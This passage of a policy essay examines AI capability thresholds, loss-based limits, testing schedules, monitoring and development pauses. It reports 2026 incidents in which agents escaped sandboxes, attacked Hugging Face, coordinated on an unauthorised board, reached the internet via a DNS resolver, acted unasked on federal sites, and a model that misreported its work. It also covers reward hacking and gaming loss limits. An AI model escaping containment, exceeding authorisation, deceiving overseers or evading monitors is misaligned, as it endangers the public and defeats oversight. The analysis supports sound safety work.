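| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The best models' scores on Epoch AI's own index have risen by about 16.6 points a year, so if both versions use the same scale, the gap equals about 11 months of progress. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

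Kaplan concludes that training loss tends to indicate a model's minimum ability but not its maximum, and a safety limit needs to bound the maximum. OpenAI's longer record supports his conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, so a limit on loss would have missed most of it.

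### Moving the number

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can change the loss without changing the model's ability much. Some differences in loss are unintentional. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim points out, and shorter tokens are easier to predict. Suppose that one company's model has a loss of 0.76 per token on a text of 1,000 tokens, a total of 760. If a rival's model divides the same text into 1,200 tokens and predicts it equally well, its loss is 0.63 per token. The rival appears to have passed Pachocki's window even though it is no further ahead. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference.

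The tests still differ, since each company uses its own code. Kaplan therefore compares the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights. A shared public test would soon leak into training data. An independent body could keep a shared test secret, but would need access to each company's unreleased models. Kaplan favours placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

Deliberately cheating a limit on training loss is easy in principle. A company could train a model to give a probability of one in a million to a symbol that makes up 1% of the test. Each appearance of the symbol would add 13.8 to the total loss, and a loss of 0.76 would become 0.89. The model would be almost as useful as before, and later training could restore the symbol. An auditor who looked at the losses token by token would catch this trick at once, but might not catch a subtler one. Davidmanheim still thinks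 loss is harder to game than most alternatives, which seems right for a careless company but less so for one determined to cheat.

### A push towards riskier training

The third drawback is that if a limit kept developers from improving pretraining, the first stage of training, they would put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Pretraining teaches a model to predict text written mostly by people, while reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score. That can include passing the marking program's checks without doing the work, as METR found on its longest tasks. So a model with the same overall ability could be harder to trust if more of that ability came from reinforcement learning.

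This is a good argument against limiting loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. His phrase "and other measurements" could include a limit on ability measured after all training. Kaplan wants three measures: a combined capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three require a trained model, and the first two also depend on good elicitation. A developer can measure loss during training without clever prompts, so it would be a mistake to drop it.

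### How much gets through

The forum post Ivanov, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, puts a number on the leak. Vladimir Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted

capability score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date,

where the loss is that of the model before post-training, adjusted for differences in tokens. The value of *c* shows how fast ability rises when loss stays the same. It came to 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall. Dividing one by the other gives 52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

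The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other material. This partly answers another of Ord's objections to OpenAI's curve, which is that newer models train on more code and so do better on a test made of code.

If the estimate carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at best roughly halve the pace of progress. If a dangerous ability lies 10 points above today's best model, models improving at 16.6 points a year would reach it in about seven months. Under the limit, they would take about 14 months, or 10 to 21 given the estimate's interval. Ivanov notes that halving the pace may still be worthwhile, and could even be the right amount of slowing.

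He is cautious about whether it carries over, especially because companies under a limit would work harder on post-training than the developers in his data had reason to. There could also be an error in the other direction, because developers of open-weight models can train on the answers of stronger closed models, and a limit would hold those closed models back too.

A larger problem is that every model in the sample is a reasoning model, so the estimate describes steady improvement after that method was known. Between the releases of GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's models gained 22 points on the index at almost the same loss. At Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year, that would have taken more than three years. The comparison is rough, because the companies and the versions of the index differ, but it suggests that the 52% figure is a poor guide to what happens when somebody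 finds a new post-training method.

### What each limit can catch

The two kinds of limit fail in different places:

| Source of new ability | Limit on training compute | Limit on pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| A larger first stage of training | Catches it | Catches it |
| Better algorithms for the first stage | Misses it | Catches it |
| More reinforcement learning | Counts the operations, which may be few | Misses it |
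| More computing at answer time | Misses it | Misses it |
| Better prompts and tools | Misses it | Misses it |

Whether a limit applies to an advance doesn't depend on whether anyone planned it. Both limits would apply to an unplanned ability that arrived with a larger model, as GPT-3's arithmetic did, even if nobody had thought to test for it. OpenAI developed reasoning models on purpose, and neither limit would have applied to them. Together, the limits cover more than either does alone, but they still miss the last two rows of the table and most of the third.

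Either limit also lets developers keep looking for better methods while it holds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, takes up this point from Kaplan's reply, and the AI policy writer Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar one in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year during a two-year limit, the first large training run afterwards would gain a ninefold improvement all at once. The limit would thus have produced a discontinuity just when developers had decided it was safe to continue.

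In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest restricting all the computing power a company uses to make AI more capable, not just the size of one training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies use a lot of computing power to experiment with training recipes, so this restriction would also slow the search for new methods. Somebody would have to decide which work counts, and Westover and Sheffield sensibly prefer to count too much rather than too little. However, they treat work that needs little computing power as negligible, so the restriction could miss discoveries like that of the players who got GPT-3 to reason step by step, which took almost no computing power.

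## What could keep thresholds useful when forecasts fail?

A safety margin gives a developer time to build safeguards, and a simple calculation with invented numbers indicates how much. Suppose that a model's ability doubles every *d* months, on a scale such as the length of the hacking tasks it can complete. Its developer starts work on safeguards when the model is *B* doublings below a threshold. Then

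warning time = *B* × *d*.

If the doubling time is four months, a margin of two doublings gives the developer eight months. One unforeseen jump of 1.5 doublings would cut that to two months.

Faster progress shortens the warning time even without a sudden jump in capabilities. When the AI Security Institute's estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks fell from eight months to 4.7, a margin of two doublings shrank from 16 months to about nine.

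### What more frequent tests add

The formula assumes that the developer notices as soon as the model comes within the margin. If the developer tests every *T* months, the model may come within it just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, which cuts the warning to *B* × *d* − *T*. A jump of *J* doublings between the two tests cuts it further, to (*B* − *J*) × *d* − *T*:

| Time between tests | Shortest warning, steady progress | Shortest warning, jump of 1.5 doublings |
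|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | None (model crossed 4 months before the test) |
| 3 months | 5 months | None (model crossed 1 month before the test) |
| 1 month | 7 months | 1 month |
| Continuous testing | 8 months | 2 months |

Testing monthly instead of every six months adds five months in both columns, but no testing schedule can recover the six months lost to the jump.

If the safeguards take *L* months to build, the developer needs a margin of *J* + (*T* + *L*)/*d* doublings. With six months of building, a test every three months, ability doubling every four months and the same jump, the margin is 3.75 doublings, so work has to start when the model has about a thirteenth of the dangerous ability. If ability doubles every two months instead, the margin is six doublings, and work has to start at a sixty-fourth. The developer also has to choose *J*, which means forecasting the size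 of the largest surprise.

### Wider margins

A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by preparing for a dangerous capability level before its models are known to have reached it. The developer then doesn't have to detect exactly when a model reaches that level. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, according to a short Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025).

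The extra room lasted about eight months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company decided its unreleased model Astra might have reached Critical, the next level up. OpenAI was still moving its research onto more secure systems at the time. Eleven days later, many of its experiments were still on hold because they did not meet the new standard.

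A company that sets wide margins also has to apply safeguards to weak models. These safeguards take engineers' time and sometimes block legitimate users, and the company's competitors may not take on the same burden. If the margin is so wide that every leading model falls within it, the threshold no longer helps anyone decide which models need the most attention.

### Tests during training

Developers can also test a model during training. A new training technique or tool is a likely cause of a jump in capabilities, so it makes sense to test after each one and not only at fixed intervals.

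Testing only before release would have come too late to prevent the most serious incident of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox, a closed computing environment, and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating on an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

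OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

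This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, a substantial increase but probably a reasonable one after an attack by hundreds of agents. But monitoring detects what a model does, so it can miss an ability the model has not yet used.

### Precursors and open-ended searches

Some abilities have recognisable precursors. Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of a simulated network attack before any model completed all of them. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on which such signs would make planners reconsider their assumptions. Their examples include an AI system independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

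Precursor tests take fewer resources than a full trial and can provide a warning before a model has the final ability. However, their designers must already know which ability worries them and roughly how a model would acquire it. A list of known concerns would not have warned the mousepox researchers, whose discovery was unplanned.

Open-ended searches don't need such a list, but they need luck or many attempts. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it, and they would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. If a million users then each hold one conversation a day, the model will do it about 100 times a day. Testers also have to recognise the behaviour as dangerous, which is harder when nobody has told them what to look for.

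### Staged release, incident reports and outside evaluators

In a staged release, the developer extends the search by giving a small group of customers access first, and can withdraw the model if they discover something alarming. In the same example, 10,000 early customers would run into the behaviour about once a day. GPT-3's users found within weeks that it did arithmetic better when it worked step by step, so even a short first stage could reveal a lot.

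Governments have begun to ask for staged releases. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6, with each customer approved individually. Such approval delays useful work and gives considerable power to whoever grants it. Carefully chosen customers may also be the least likely to try what an attacker would. Staging offers little protection once a developer has published a model's weights.

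Incident reports can warn other companies about model behaviour that surprised one of them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models. But it also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to TechRadar. Without a standard, each company can decide what counts as an incident, and a company that reports honestly may look more dangerous than one that hides its incidents. Detailed reports may also give attackers useful information. Even a perfect reporting system could warn only of incidents similar to those that had already happened.

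Outside evaluators reduce reliance on a company's own account. METR wrote that its report on the July attack was much stronger because OpenAI was willing to share broader datasets. Anthropic, by contrast, blacked out much of the key evidence in METR's report on Anthropic's research. In both cases, what METR could report depended on the company's permission.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. Williams and Freund report the company's explanation that there are no well-established organisations to do more. They reply that a promise to work with such organisations would help to create them. This is a good answer, although giving more outsiders access to unreleased models would also increase the number of people who could leak secrets.

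### Improving the forecasts

Some researchers think the best response to poor forecasts is to make better ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores, which are cheaper to collect than trial results, but they also want better trials to base the predictions on. Each trial would compare people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. Without the AI-only group, researchers cannot tell whether a person working with a model contributed to the result or merely passed on the model's answer. The distinction matters for forecasting because a user's lack of skill offers little protection if the model can do the whole task.

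Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make real weapons, so they need safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an example of a minimum standard, that a stand-in should explain a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. This is a low standard, because a stand-in that only just met it would reduce the typical prediction error by about 13% compared with guessing the average. It would be useful for deciding which models to test further, but much too weak to justify releasing a model.

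Sarma and colleagues put less weight on exact dates. They suggest treating AI forecasts as defence planners treat the risk of a war or a terrorist attack, preparing for it without first agreeing on its probability. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because a government learns little from a 20% chance of some event unless it also knows how its own actions would change that figure. They recommend tracking several indicators continuously to catch abrupt changes that an annual review would find too late.

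These are sensible improvements, but they would help least with an ability that nobody has thought to ask about.

### Building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would rely much less on forecasts. In a 2024 essay they argued that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate and no tested theory from which to derive one, so they have to use judgement. No one can measure how good that judgement is, because people who predict common events well may not predict rare ones well. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament supports this point, since participants' short-term accuracy had almost no relation to the risk of catastrophe they predicted.

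Their argument was about extinction, and forecasts of particular abilities are more trustworthy because people can score them within a few years. But the argument still has some force when applied to forecasts of whether those abilities will lead to harm, for which there is the least evidence.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor propose basing policy on resilience, by which they mean defences that limit harm whichever model an attacker uses. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email providers and browser developers are better placed to stop the fraud, and their filters work just as well on messages written by people. Such defences don't depend on predicting when a model will cross a threshold. They can also protect against an ability nobody foresaw, as long as the resulting attack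 relies on a known weak point.

The main difficulty is having enough time to build defences. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. That expectation is also a forecast, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt AI. Defences take years to build in some fields, and governments can't pay for all of them, so they still need some idea of which threats to take seriously.

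A related proposal is to treat an ability's first appearance in a model as the warning, so nobody needs to have predicted it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has called the months between an ability's arrival in a leading model and its spread to many others an "adaptation buffer". Only a few companies have the ability at first, so defenders can use those months to find and fix the weaknesses it exposes.

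The AI Security Institute's measurements suggest that models with published weights catch up to the leading models in hacking after about four to seven months. That may be enough time to repair many known software flaws, but probably not to replace old computer systems or prepare for a new disease. The delay has also been shrinking, and it helps outsiders only if the leading company notices the ability and tells them.

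The buffer also does not protect anyone from the first model itself. Agents belonging to a leading developer attacked Hugging Face before anyone else could have copied them. An article in Tech Policy Press concludes from the incident that no company can secure AI agents alone, and that securing them requires the kind of cooperation the internet has long depended on. Resilience would therefore have to include defences against the developers' own mistakes.

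### Stopping until safety is shown

A third group would slow or halt development at set points until developers can show that it is safe to continue. Only a halt, of these repairs, can add time after a jump. In the opening example, the developer had two months left after the jump. If its safeguards took six months to build, it could stop improving the model for four months to finish them in time.

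This position now has support inside the leading companies. OpenAI says it will advocate for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The common limits Pachocki proposed would put the burden of proof on the developer. Development would wait until someone showed that the model was safe, whereas under an ordinary threshold it continues until someone shows that the model is dangerous.

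The usual objection, which Anthropic raised when it dropped its promise to pause, is that a company that stops alone falls behind. Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning, but point out that a real pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have moved others to act. They add that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

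Coordination has not been easy. At a staff meeting in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary joint pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui notes that competitors may be hard to persuade. Later that month, President Donald Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

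A halt still requires foresight, because someone must choose the stopping points and decide what would count as proof of safety. No developer can prove that a model lacks every dangerous ability, including those nobody has imagined, so any workable rule has to accept weaker evidence. The standard has to be strict enough that the halt does more than delay development, but not so strict that development never resumes.

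### OpenAI's pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models because of something one of them had already done. Earlier, after the Hugging Face attack, it had suspended reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It had also postponed its largest planned training run and announced stronger security on 18 August.

On 20 September an agent working on an information-search task got round that security. It was not supposed to have internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the agent sent questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Five days later OpenAI published a report, admitted to a gap in its controls, and said it would resume training only after confirming that it had closed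 the gap and testing the system further.

OpenAI's account and the outside reporting differ mainly on how much went wrong. OpenAI described a specific flaw that it could repair. Kahn concluded that the improvements announced in August had not been enough. He also reported that Transluce, an independent research group, had found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

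In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports for the Associated Press that the training pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

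Three days after announcing the pause, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of honestly reporting what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

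The same trait can make a model both more useful and more dangerous. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites the Journal's report that OpenAI had expected a major improvement in handling tasks without human help. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would probably have shown progress.

Shelving the model is the better example of acting on observation, because OpenAI found the problem before customers could use the model. The company needed only a test and an earlier model for comparison, not a forecast. But it chose the tests and set the standard for passing them itself. A rule that each model must behave no worse than the last also would not require models to become safe. The decision was easier than a full halt, since OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

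The training pause lasted about four weeks. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming training with stronger defences. Four weeks is about a quarter of the four-month doubling time in the opening example. That is enough time to close a known gap but not to build a new kind of safeguard.

The pause also came after an agent had escaped. OpenAI could learn from that failure without serious harm because the agent had only sent questions to a chatbot. If the first sign of a dangerous ability were an epidemic, a pause would come too late to prevent it, so for such dangers developers have to act on weaker evidence, such as forecasts, precursors and safety margins.
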